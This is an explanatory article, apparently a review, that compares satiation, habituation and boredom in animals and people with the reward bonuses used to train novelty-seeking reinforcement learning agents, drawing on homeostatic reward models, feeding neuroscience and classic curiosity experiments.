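# Satiation, habituation and boredom in novelty-seeking AI agents and in biological appetites

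## What are satiation, habituation and boredom, and what marks an appetite?

Novelty-seeking agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error and earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, gathering information or gaining control over their surroundings. Designers add these rewards because an agent rewarded only for finishing its task may never discover the actions that finish it. They often describe the result in words from biology, such as curiosity, boredom or a hunger for information. An animal's hunger stops once the animal has eaten and returns some hours later. An artificial drive (an internal state or reward signal that pushes an agent towards one kind of outcome) may or may not behave like that. Finding out requires precise definitions of the biological words, which are easy to confuse.

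Three people eating lasagne might stop for different reasons. One is full. Another has had enough lasagne but would happily start on the ice cream. The third could eat more but is restless and wants to leave the table. An observer who only counted forkfuls could not tell these reasons apart.

Satiation is the fall of an internal drive because the agent has consumed what the drive pushed it towards. A full diner is satiated and needs several hours before eating again. Habituation is the weakening of a response to one repeated stimulus. The response recovers after a pause, and fatigue does not cause the weakening. A diner who is tired of lasagne has habituated to it and needs a different dish. Boredom is a state that pushes an agent away from an activity that no longer offers enough information or value. A restless diner no longer wants to go on with the activity and needs something else to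 do.

Stevenson, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety*, measured satiation over a single lunch of lasagne and ice cream. The 48 undergraduates who ate it marked their hunger on a 120-millimetre line before and after, and the average fell from 77 to 22. They also rated snack foods, and on trials with no distracting taste or smell, their desire for a snack they were only looking at fell from 75 to 47, while their liking for a snack in the mouth fell from 84 to 64. Their drive to eat therefore fell a long way but did not disappear. *Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* explains that food researchers usually distinguish "satiation", which ends a meal, from "satiety", which delays the next one. In its broader sense, satiation means any fall in a drive caused by consumption, which includes both.

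Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, use a definition of boredom from the psychologist Eastwood and his colleagues: "wanting but being unable to engage in satisfying activity". Theories differ on whether the main cause is monotony, poor attention or a lack of meaning. Seiler and Dan liken boredom to hunger because both signal a shortage, which for boredom is a shortage of information. Boredom is more than habituation to many things at once. Someone who has habituated to a ticking clock no longer notices it and may be content.

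### The criteria for habituation

Habituation has the most exact definition of the three, because researchers have worked on a shared list of its characteristics since the 1960s. The list in current use comes from Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*. Rankin and her co-authors, who between them studied many species, met in August 2007 to revise the older criteria, and they added one on long-term habituation. In shortened form the ten are:

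1. Repeating a stimulus lowers the response until it levels off.
2. If the stimulus stops, the response recovers at least in part.
3. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster or further.
4. More frequent stimuli make the fall faster or deeper, and the recovery quicker.
5. Weaker stimuli make the fall faster or deeper, and very intense ones may produce none.
6. Repetition can go on having effects after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery.
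7. The fall is partly specific to the repeated stimulus.
8. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, brings back the response to the original. This is dishabituation.
9. Repeating that different stimulus weakens its power to dishabituate.
10. Some schedules of repetition have effects that last for hours, days or weeks.

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, treat only two of these as necessary, the decline and the recovery, and regard the rest as extra structure that only some habituating systems have. They show why recovery matters by trying to build the simplest system that habituates. Their first attempt multiplies the response by a factor that shrinks as time passes. The response falls with each repetition, but it keeps falling after the stimulus stops, so the system fails the recovery criterion. Recovery requires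 a fading memory of recent stimuli.

Their next version has such a memory. A quantity x rises with each stimulus and decays between stimuli, and the larger x is, the weaker the response. Suppose each stimulus adds 1 to x, x halves in every interval, and the response equals 1/(1 + x), with x measured just before the stimulus arrives. The first response is 1. By the second stimulus, x has fallen to 0.5, so the response is 0.67. The next two responses are 0.57 and 0.53, and the series settles at 0.5. If the experimenter then waits six intervals instead of one, x falls to about 0.03 and the response recovers to 0.97.

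The division in that formula makes the system nonlinear. This matters because Smart and colleagues prove that no linear system with fixed rules and a response that never goes negative can habituate. A linear system's response to two stimuli together is the sum of its responses to each, so an earlier stimulus cannot reduce the response to a later one. The nonlinearity can be very modest. A simple electronic circuit with a capacitor and diodes can habituate, and so can a single-celled animal. Meeting the two necessary criteria is therefore not evidence of a need, let alone a feeling.

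Dishabituation is the more useful criterion for working out why a response fell, though habituation can occur without it. Suppose a person has stopped flinching at a slamming door, then flinches at it again after a sudden bright flash. The flash did not rest any muscles, so tired muscles cannot have been the reason the flinching stopped. The same reasoning helps to separate habituation from satiation. A noise does not change how much water is in a rat's body, so if a rat that has stopped working for water starts again after a strange noise, lack of thirst cannot fully explain why it stopped.

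Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that psychologists have often confused satiation with habituation. Their best example is an animal that works to switch on a light. The light cannot be consumed and meets no bodily need, yet responding for it declines markedly within a session. They also found that animals could respond less when the light came more often, whereas animals working for food or water usually respond more when the reward comes more often. Criterion 4 predicts this reversal. They admit that satiation is hard to rule out for food and water, and propose that every reward habituates, but at different speeds. In older studies, people whom an experimenter had praised before a task improved less when praised during it, and psychologists attributed this to a satiated need for approval. Lloyd and colleagues point out that the designs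 of those studies cannot distinguish satiation from habituation to praise.

### Rewards, bonuses and trained agents

The AI agents in this comparison come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through trial and error with numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. In a maze, the state might be the agent's position, the action a step in some direction, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to the probabilities of the available actions.

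Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one reason for discounting. In a task with no end, an agent that keeps collecting reward could have an infinite return, and the mathematics would then have no way to rank one policy above another. With γ below 1, a constant reward has a finite return. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 100 when γ is 0.99.

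A bonus is an extra reward that the designer pays for novelty, information or control, on top of the reward for the task. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, write the sum as

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ is the reward for the task, rⁱ the bonus and β the weight that the designer gives the bonus. Their agent learned to play Atari video games, including some in which points are so rare that random play hardly ever finds any. They note that designers typically train such agents on the whole sum but judge them on rᵉ alone. The bonus is a training aid, and nobody counts it in the final score.

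A property of the novelty bonus is not automatically a property of the agent trained with it. Like any reward, the bonus influences the agent through training, when the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the numerical weights that produce the agent's actions. Once the designer freezes those weights and deploys the agent, it picks its actions from its inputs and the frozen weights, and many systems no longer need to compute the bonus. The *Never Give Up* agent is an exception, since its network takes the latest bonus as one of its inputs. The bonus also still influences any agent that keeps learning after deployment.

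The formula for a novelty bonus does not settle how the finished agent will behave, so the agent itself has to be observed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed a bonus that never vanishes, and they warn that the exploration it teaches becomes part of the agent's learned value estimates, where it "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained one network on many values of the bonus weight β at once, including zero. Whoever runs the agent can set β to zero and get a policy that pursues only the task, even though the bonus never fades. Conversely, an agent could be trained with a bonus for opening doors that shrinks to nothing before training ends. It may still open every door it meets, because nothing in the later training gave it a reason to stop.

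### Five marks of an appetite

An appetite is a drive that rises with deprivation, falls with consumption and then returns. Hunger is the model case, and it suggests five marks for judging whether another drive is an appetite. People confuse habituation with appetite partly because habituation shares some of these marks.

| Mark | Hunger | A habituating response |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with deprivation | A missed meal makes food more attractive | A pause restores the response; in the minimal model, never above its starting level |
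| Falls with consumption | Eating lowers it | Exposure lowers it, with or without consumption |
| Recovers after a pause | It returns as the last meal wears off | Yes, by definition |
| Falls most for the thing just consumed | Another dish keeps more of its appeal | Often: other stimuli still draw a response |
| Has a set point past which more is unwelcome | An overfull diner refuses food | No: the response merely levels off |

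The evidence is firmer for some rows than for others. Animal researchers generally accept that deprivation raises the drive, and they restrict food or water so that animals will work for it. For the fourth mark, Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, asked volunteers to rate the pleasantness of several foods on a 100-millimetre line before and after eating their fill of one. Ratings fell by 24.7 millimetres for the eaten food and by only 3.8 for the others.

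The set point is harder to identify. It is the level of an internal variable that the body or agent acts to maintain, and past it, more of the same should be actively unpleasant, not just unwanted. The ratings that Stevenson and colleagues collected could not show this, because their scale for desire ran from "Not at all" to "A lot" and did not measure disgust. However, when the researchers asked students to describe in writing what it would be like to eat a particular food right then, the students gave more negative and fewer positive answers after lunch than before it. This is consistent with a drive that can change from desire to aversion, but it does not show at what point the change happens.

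Eating also depends on factors outside the five marks. *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight* lists the availability of food, a person's psychological traits and the social setting among the influences on appetite, and any of these can start or prolong a meal. The marks describe the underlying cycle. A drive can have some of them without the others, so asking which marks an artificial drive has is more informative than asking whether it is an appetite.

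### Three senses of "without bound"

The worry about a drive that never satiates is that it might grow without bound, which could mean at least three things. The reward for a single step may have no upper limit. The total reward may keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Or the agent may never reach a state in which it would stop trying.

With hunger, the reward from a single forkful is limited, and so is the effort put into a meal, but the total eaten over a lifetime has no such limit. The students in the lunch experiment stopped eating after an average of 221 grams of lasagne and 79 grams of ice cream. Somebody who ate that lunch every day for sixty years would eat more than six and a half tonnes of food, and would have stopped, satisfied, nearly 22,000 times. Nobody thinks hunger is insatiable just because people eat more in total the longer they live.

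Artificial agents can combine the three differently. An agent that has to sell one house by Friday, with the sale price as its reward, has no ceiling on that reward, but its work ends on Friday. An agent that earns at most 1 point per step forever has a ceiling on each step's reward but no stopping point. Discounting does not give it one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its return is never more than 100, but the return counts only future rewards. After a million steps, those can still be worth up to 100, so the agent has as much reason to continue as it had on the first step.

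## How does hunger switch itself off?

The simplest explanation for why a meal ends is that eating removes the need that started it. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of motivation on this idea, known as drive-reduction theory. In this theory, a bodily need produces a drive, and an outcome is rewarding when it reduces that drive. A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press again, because the food made it less hungry. Once the rat has eaten enough, the drive is gone and food stops being a reward. Hull's theory explains both learning and satiation with a single mechanism. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe it as the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

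### Reward without food

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged, so under Hull's theory it should not reward a hungry rat. Yet rats drink more saccharin solution than water, and will run a maze or press a bar to get it. Hull's theory could explain this if rats had learned to associate sweetness with food, but that association should fade when they keep tasting sweetness without getting food. The psychologists Sheffield and Roby, who published their saccharin experiments in 1950, argued that hungry rats' responses did not fade in this way. Rats kept short of food for 30 days have sometimes even preferred saccharin to a weak glucose solution that would have fed them.

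Later work weakened this objection without removing it. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a liquid and drink more of it. But without nutrition, taste was a much weaker reward and, unlike sucrose, did not lead the animals to respond more over time. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* reports that saccharin also affects the body by lowering blood sugar, apparently because the body has learned to prepare for real sugar when it tastes something sweet. This does not obviously help Hull, since a fall in blood sugar should increase the need for food.

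Food can also reward animals that are hardly hungry. *Ingestive Classics*, a series of retrospectives from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, recounts an experiment that Sclafani and Nissenbaum published in 1988. Their rats always had as much nutritionally complete chow as they wanted. Whenever the rats drank one flavour, a tube delivered a carbohydrate solution into their stomachs. They developed a 96% preference for that flavour, which persisted in later tests without the carbohydrate. The experiment shows that a reward need not relieve any serious shortage, though it does not refute Hull outright, because even freely fed rats get slightly hungry between meals.

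### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin restated Hull's theory in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as its glucose level and temperature, each with its own set point. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and so on. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive climbs as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in the drive:

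r = D(before) − D(after)

An outcome that increases the drive has a negative reward and acts as a punishment.

If an animal has only one variable, its store of food, and n is 4 and m is 2, its drive is the square of its deficit. The animal starts 10 units short and eats meals of 2 units each.

| Meal | Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
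| 1 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 too many | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The meals are identical, but the first gives nine times as much reward as the fifth, and the sixth gives negative reward. An agent that maximises this reward stops after five meals without a separate instruction to stop.

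The falling rewards match what animals do. Experimenters can measure how much a rat values food by demanding more lever presses for each successive portion and noting when the rat gives up. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hungrier rats kept pressing longer, as did rats working for larger portions. Their formula also accounts for how one need suppresses another. If the animal in the table is 10 units short of water as well as food, the reward for its first meal is only about 23 instead of 36, because the meal leaves most of the combined drive in place.

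The formula makes a riskier prediction, that a portion can be too large to be rewarding. For an animal 10 units short, a single portion of 10 units gives a reward of 100, a portion of 20 gives none, and anything larger is a punishment. Older models multiply the size of a portion by the animal's hunger, so a bigger portion is always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that experimenters use this difference to tell the theories apart.

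### Why the total reward has a limit

The first five meals in the table pay 100 in total, which is exactly the drive the animal started with. The drive after one meal is also the drive before the next, so the intermediate values cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

where D₀ is the starting drive and D_T the final one. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A distance cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed D₀, however long the agent lives and however much it eats.

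This holds only if getting hungry counts as a loss. Suppose the animal reaches its set point, uses up 2 units of food and then eats 2 more. Its drive rises from 0 to 4 and falls back to 0. If the rise gives a reward of −4, it cancels the 4 gained from eating, and the animal's lifetime total is still 100 after a thousand cycles. If the designer of an artificial agent rewarded the falls and ignored the rises, every cycle would add 4 and the total would grow forever. The agent could gain more reward by starving itself, since letting the deficit return to 10 before eating would add another 100 each time. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by treating every rise in the drive as a punishment.

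Unlike an agent that earns a point at every step, an agent at its set point can only avoid losses. It will keep eating for the rest of its life, but only as fast as its body uses food.

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal, provided that the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ, and for any path that ends at the set point, the return is

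D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can raise its return only by reducing the discounted sum of all its later distances from the set point. The policy that collects the most reward therefore keeps the body closest to the set point.

When γ is 1, the second term vanishes and the total reward no longer depends on the route. Suppose two animals are each 10 units short. One eats 10 units at once and gets a reward of 100. The other first lets its deficit grow to 12, for a reward of −44, and then eats 12 units, for a reward of 144. Without discounting, both end up with 100, so the theory gives no reason to avoid the detour, even one long enough to kill the animal. With γ at 0.9, the detour yields only −44 + 0.9 × 144 = 85.6. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount future rewards at all.

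The proof concerns the best policy, which an animal still has to learn. Keramati and Gutkin therefore simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point without knowing which direction was better. Over 1,500 steps, the agents' average state settled at the set point. None strayed more than 61 units from it, but at least one strayed 60 units or more, which would kill an animal that could not survive a deviation that large.

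### Stopping before the body absorbs anything

A real animal has to stop eating before its deficit disappears, because digestion is slow and it would otherwise eat far too much. The same is true of drinking. The review *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* explains that drinking quenches thirst within a few minutes, before the gut has absorbed the water.

Keramati and Gutkin deal with the delay by separating reward from satiation. In their model, the animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what a mouthful will do for its body, and this estimate immediately sets the reward. The mouthful's actual contents determine how far the deficit falls.

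They support the separation with experiments that McFarland published in 1969. McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and added a yellow key. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. They pecked it more and more, then less as their thirst went away. For the others, the yellow key sent the same amount of water to the stomach through a tube, and they showed no interest in the key. Yet when McFarland varied how much water went by each route, only the total determined when the animals stopped. Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats did learn from stomach infusions, perhaps because they could associate the infusions with a distinctive flavour.

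In the model, saccharin appeals to a rat because the rat overestimates how much each sip will reduce its deficit. Suppose a rat that is 10 units short expects each sip to supply 2 units, but gets none. The first sip gives a reward of 36. The deficit is still 10, so every later sip also gives 36 until the rat corrects its estimate. The rewards no longer cancel, so their total has no limit. Taste was a weak reward in the experiments by Beeler and colleagues, which suggests that animals correct such mistakes at least partly.

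Neurons that drive hunger can become less active before an animal starts eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, studied AgRP neurons in mice, which become more active when the animal is short of energy and make a full mouse eat voraciously when activated artificially. The researchers gave the neurons a protein whose glow tracks their activity and measured the light through an optical fibre. When they gave chow to ten mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, with 96% of the change complete before the first bite. Popular accounts that describe the neurons as shutting off at the sight of food overstate this drop.

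Further tests showed that the response depended on the prospect of a meal. A rubber stopper the size of a piece of chow had little effect, as did chow given to mice that had not fasted. In fasted mice, peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%. When the peanut butter was in a container, so the mice could see and smell it but not eat it, the signal had fallen by 39% after two minutes. When it was hidden beneath the cage, so they could only smell it, the signal had fallen by 12% after one minute, and the effect was gone within eight. When the researchers took chow away before the mice could eat much of it, the signal climbed back, though about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

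The optical fibre measured many cells at once, so its signal could have hidden differences among them. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes recordings from individual neurons. These recordings also showed slow changes in line with the body's energy needs and fast ones in response to food.

Why does a mouse eat at all if its hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons, quieten when food appears? Chen and colleagues suggest that activity in these neurons may be unpleasant. A mouse that found food but did not eat it would feel the unpleasantness return, and would learn to eat what it found. Other experiments support part of this account. Mice learned to avoid the experience of having their AgRP neurons artificially activated, and came to prefer flavours and places that researchers paired with inhibiting the neurons. Mice also learned to avoid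 the activation of neurons that promote thirst.

However, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that activity in AgRP neurons before a meal continues to drive eating once the meal has begun, and that mice can learn a preference from it. Thirst neurons had no lasting effect of this kind. So relief from discomfort is probably only part of what makes eating rewarding.

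Thirst involves anticipation too. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory made the fibre recordings of hunger neurons, later recorded thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain region that responds to the composition of the blood. According to the Kavli Foundation's *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study*, these neurons anticipate how drinking will change the body, and cold water shuts down their activity. They combine signals from the mouth with information about the blood, so an animal can stop drinking before its blood returns to normal.

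Bodies can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin modelled a 1980 experiment in which researchers injected rats with alcohol every day, always after the same cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents rewarded for staying near a set temperature learned to do the same, so acting before a deficit arises is compatible with a homeostatic drive.

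### Pleasure, displeasure and room for dessert

The French physiologist Michel Cabanac used the word "alliesthesia" for a change in how pleasant a stimulus is, caused by a change inside the body. *Sensory pleasure* gives temperature as an example: warm things are pleasant to a person who is too cold, and cold things to a person who is too hot. The homeostatic formula predicts this, because warming a chilled body moves it towards its set point and warming an overheated one moves it further away.

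Cabanac's experiments on sweetness, summarised in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981), suggest that a slow process inside the body curbs appetite. After volunteers swallowed 50 grams of glucose, they found sugar solutions less pleasant, but their ratings of salty solutions did not change. The effect took about 45 minutes to peak. It also occurred when a tube delivered the glucose directly to the stomach, but not when volunteers rinsed their mouths with sugar and spat it out. Rats' faces showed acceptance of sugar dripped into their mouths, but changed to signs of aversion after glucose went into their stomachs.

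Rolls and colleagues found a faster and more selective effect, which they called sensory-specific satiety. They asked 32 students to taste eight foods and rate them from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then ate as much as they wanted of one of the foods. Two minutes later, the average rating had fallen by 0.97 for the food they had eaten and by 0.27 for the others. The difference was still there after 20 minutes. The exception was roast beef, which students liked just as much after a meal of it.

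In a second experiment, 24 students ate their fill of either sausages or cheese on crackers and then received an unexpected second course. Those who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules of it on average, while those who got the other food ate 2,937. A general signal of fullness cannot explain this difference, and neither can the single food store in the table above, because sausages and cheese would both fill it. But the effect on intake may depend on circumstances. In *the time course of sensory specific satiety*, the eaten food again became less pleasant within two minutes, but people ate similar amounts of a second course whether or not it was the same food.

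Most of the evidence suggests that this fast brake responds more to the experience of eating a food than to its nutrients. Another retrospective in SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes a weak effect of nutrient type but a strong effect of shared sensory qualities, so that eating one savoury food reduces the appeal of others. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* (2003) reports its result from 36 women who drank three versions of a milk-based liquid on different days. Sensory-specific satiety therefore looks rather like habituation, which Rolls and colleagues admitted they could not rule out.

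After eating their fill, the students rated the food they had eaten close to neutral, at −0.33 on average in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second. Rolls and colleagues concluded that people eat a food until it stops being pleasant, and stop before it becomes unpleasant. The animal in the table does the same when it stops after the fifth meal. People may therefore seldom experience the punishment beyond the set point, because they usually stop when they become indifferent to the food.

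### When the brake fails

People often eat more than they need, and some of the mechanisms that end a meal make this easier. Satiety is partly specific to each food, so people tend to keep eating when a meal is varied. In one comparison, people ate 60% more in a four-course meal than in a single-course one. Rolls and colleagues suggested that constant access to varied foods could contribute to obesity, but noted that its long-term effects on weight were unknown.

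Very tasty food can weaken the brake more directly. Keramati and Gutkin represent the effect of tastiness by adding a fixed amount, T, to the reward for each portion, whatever the animal's state. If T is 6, the sixth meal in the table gives a reward of −4 + 6 = 2, so the animal eats it. The seventh would raise the drive from 4 to 16 and give −12 + 6 = −6, so the animal stops after the sixth, one meal later than it would without T. But T also removes the limit on total reward. Each time the animal uses up 2 units and eats them again, the changes in drive cancel but the 6 remains, so its total reward keeps growing for as long as it lives.

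Memory can prompt eating without hunger. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* reports that mice that had eaten in a place while hungry later ate more there, even when full. The researchers compared them with mice that had been hungry there but had found no food, and concluded that the place's association with food, more than with hunger, drove the extra eating.

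Some researchers doubt that the body has set points. They argue that a stable weight may be only a "settling point", where opposing influences happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since any such balance can be written as a drive with its minimum at the settling point. But the distinction still matters in practice. If the price and taste of food are among the influences, the balance will shift when food becomes cheaper or tastier, and the body may do little to resist.

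Addictive drugs can override satiation entirely. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory does not yet explain drug addiction, but suggest that a set point that rises with experience might. Suppose that each time a user reaches the set point, it moves up by 2 units. The move lowers the user's total reward by 4, and the next dose of 2 units raises it by 4 again. Total reward never passes its old limit, but the amount of the drug in the body has to keep rising just to prevent a loss. A limit on reward therefore does not guarantee a limit on consumption. This mechanism is possible, but it is not an established account of addiction.

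Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body. They give novelty as an example of a reward without such a system, and leave open how the theory could be extended to it.

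## Does curiosity satiate as hunger does?

Keramati and Gutkin did not extend their theory to novelty, but from the 1950s onwards other psychologists had tried to explain curiosity, the wish to see something new or find something out, with ideas taken more or less directly from hunger. Some treated it as a drive that exploring reduces. Others thought that animals keep their overall level of stimulation near a set point. A later theory held that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge and ends when the gap closes. These psychologists were partly studying different things, since a person can lose interest in an object or get the answer to a question and still want more information.

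### Curiosity as a drive to be reduced

Monkeys will work on a puzzle without a reward. In 1950 the American psychologist Harry Harlow and two colleagues published an experiment with eight rhesus monkeys and a mechanical puzzle. To open the puzzle, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged hasp. There was nothing inside, but the monkeys learned to open it over about two weeks. When the researchers later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys' performance got worse. These results conflict with Hull's theory, in which an animal that has food, water and safety has little reason to do anything. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a "manipulation drive".

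Other experiments tested whether such activities are rewarding in the strict sense that an animal will learn something new to get them. Robert Butler, who ran some of these experiments, reviewed the field in *Stimulation Drives*. In one study, monkeys faced a board of screw eyes arranged in red and green pairs. The red ones came out easily, but the green ones were fixed in place. Within a few sessions the monkeys were pulling out the red ones and mostly ignoring the green, though their only reward was a few seconds with a screw eye. Other monkeys learned to tell yellow from blue in return for a look at their surroundings, or pressed a lever for 12 seconds of sound from the room where their colony lived.

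A supporter of Hull could reply that these monkeys had learned to associate handling and looking with food, but that is harder to argue for infants. Butler reports that rhesus monkeys start handling objects within days of birth and, at two or three months old, will learn simple problems with handling as the only reward.

If curiosity is a drive like hunger, exploring should reduce it, as eating reduces hunger. In a 1955 paper on the "arousal and satiation" of curiosity in rats, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that rats approached an unfamiliar object less often the longer they were exposed to it. Butler found the same pattern throughout the literature. A rat touches and sniffs a new object in its cage, but these investigations drop sharply within the first few minutes. A second object revives them at once. Chimpanzees also lose interest in an object and become interested again when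 they get another.

This fits the definition of habituation better than that of satiation, although researchers often called it satiation. If the rat had simply had enough of objects, a second one would not have interested it. In *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, Humphrey (1972) let monkeys choose between coloured lights, photographs and films, and found that two independent factors explained their choices. Interest depended mostly on how much information a picture contained, and faded rapidly if the picture did not change. Pleasure depended on qualities such as colour and brightness. An animal can therefore lose interest in something for a reason that has little to do with how pleasant it is.

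An experiment that Butler published in 1957 suggests that curiosity also rises with deprivation. He kept monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours with no view out, then unlocked a small door that they could push open to see a colony of monkeys. The longer they had been in the box, the more often they opened the door.

Responding for light resembled hunger most closely. Butler describes monkeys that spent up to eight hours in darkness and then pressed a lever for a flash of light, pressing more the longer they had been in the dark. Responding declined within a session, which Lloyd and colleagues attribute to habituation. Butler reports that it was also lower when the box was already bright, and that it fell if the animals had just seen an irregularly flashing light. Rats that could control the lighting in their cages gave themselves nearly the same amount of light every day,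 which Butler took as a sign of homeostasis.

Other results look much less like satiation. Monkeys held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch a lively scene, and went on handling mechanical devices throughout a 10-hour session. The difference probably depends on what the animals had to look at or handle. A scene such as a colony of monkeys keeps changing, so it always contains something to which the watcher has not habituated, whereas a block of wood stays the same. The mechanical devices fit this explanation less well because they did not change much either, though they did move when a monkey worked them.

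#### The missing deficit

A physiologist can measure how short of energy an animal is without watching it eat. Nobody has found a substance that a monkey runs short of when it goes without puzzles. White objected in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959) that exploration repairs no need in the body's tissues. Without an independent measure of the deficit, "curiosity drive" risks being a new name for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, had already listed proposals for separate drives to be active, to explore and to manipulate, and warned psychologists against multiplying drives "beyond reason".

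White proposed instead that much behaviour aims at having an effect on one's surroundings, which the textbook account *Competence motivation* calls effectance motivation. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause". It fits the screw eyes well. It also fits an experiment in Butler's review in which mice overwhelmingly chose a movable lever over a fixed one. It explains less well why monkeys will work just to look through a door.

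Light may meet a bodily need. Wendt, Lindsley and colleagues (1963), in *Self-maintained visual stimulation in monkeys after long-term visual deprivation*, raised newborn monkeys in darkness for 16 months, apart from an hour a day of light with no pattern in it. When the monkeys could press a lever for more of this light, they pressed at extremely high rates compared with normally reared monkeys, and the researchers called their responding "apparently insatiable". The monkeys had never seen objects by this light, so they could not have been pressing to see anything in particular. One explanation is that a developing visual system needs light. But 16 months of near-darkness could also have damaged whatever normally stops the pressing, so the result does not show that an ordinary monkey's interest in light is insatiable.

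White's objection concerns what the drive repairs, but the timing of the reward is also a problem. Keramati and Gutkin's formula defines a reward as a fall in drive. An unfamiliar object makes a monkey more curious, so under this formula finding one should count as a punishment, and the monkey should leave the door of its box shut to avoid it. Only the later fading of interest should count as a reward.

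A defender of the drive theory could answer that the monotonous box had already put the monkey in an unpleasant state, which opening the door relieved. But if the monkey is only escaping from monotony, it should not matter which new thing it finds. In an experiment that Butler describes, researchers held rats in the stem of a T-shaped maze, behind a glass door through which the rats could see one black arm and one white arm. The researchers then took the rats out and replaced one arm, so that both were black or both were white. Both colours were now equally familiar, so a rat that was only avoiding the familiar would have had no preference. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed. The rats were attracted to the change itself, which suggests that they had some memory of how the maze had looked.

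### A set point for stimulation

Hebb had reason to take monotony seriously, because its effects had just overturned his own theory. In the 1940s he had argued that the brain is naturally active and needs no drive to set it going. He liked to cite a school of about 600 pupils aged 6 to 15, whose teachers suddenly told them that they didn't have to do any work. The teachers punished pupils who disturbed others by sending them out to play, and rewarded good behaviour with more work. Hebb reports that within a day or two all the pupils found that they preferred working, within limits. He reasoned that if brains are naturally active, people should be able to think perfectly well with nothing to look at.

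His colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott at McGill University tested this. They paid students $20 a day, a large sum at the time, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch as little as possible around the clock. The students got food when they asked for it and were in no pain. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. After four or five hours, some reported that they could no longer follow a connected train of thought. They developed a need for almost any stimulation. Some could ask for a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds, and a grown man might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others repeatedly asked to hear an old stock-market report. One student who needed the money left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

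Hebb explained these results with the concept of arousal, the general level of activity that keeps the brain alert. He proposed that every sight or sound gives the brain specific information, such as where a noise came from, and also raises arousal, which the brain needs in order to use that information. A drowsy person hears the noise but does nothing, and a terrified person may also do nothing. Hebb cites studies of fires and floods in which only 12 to 25% of people responded intelligently. Plotted against arousal, the effectiveness of behaviour rises to a peak and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

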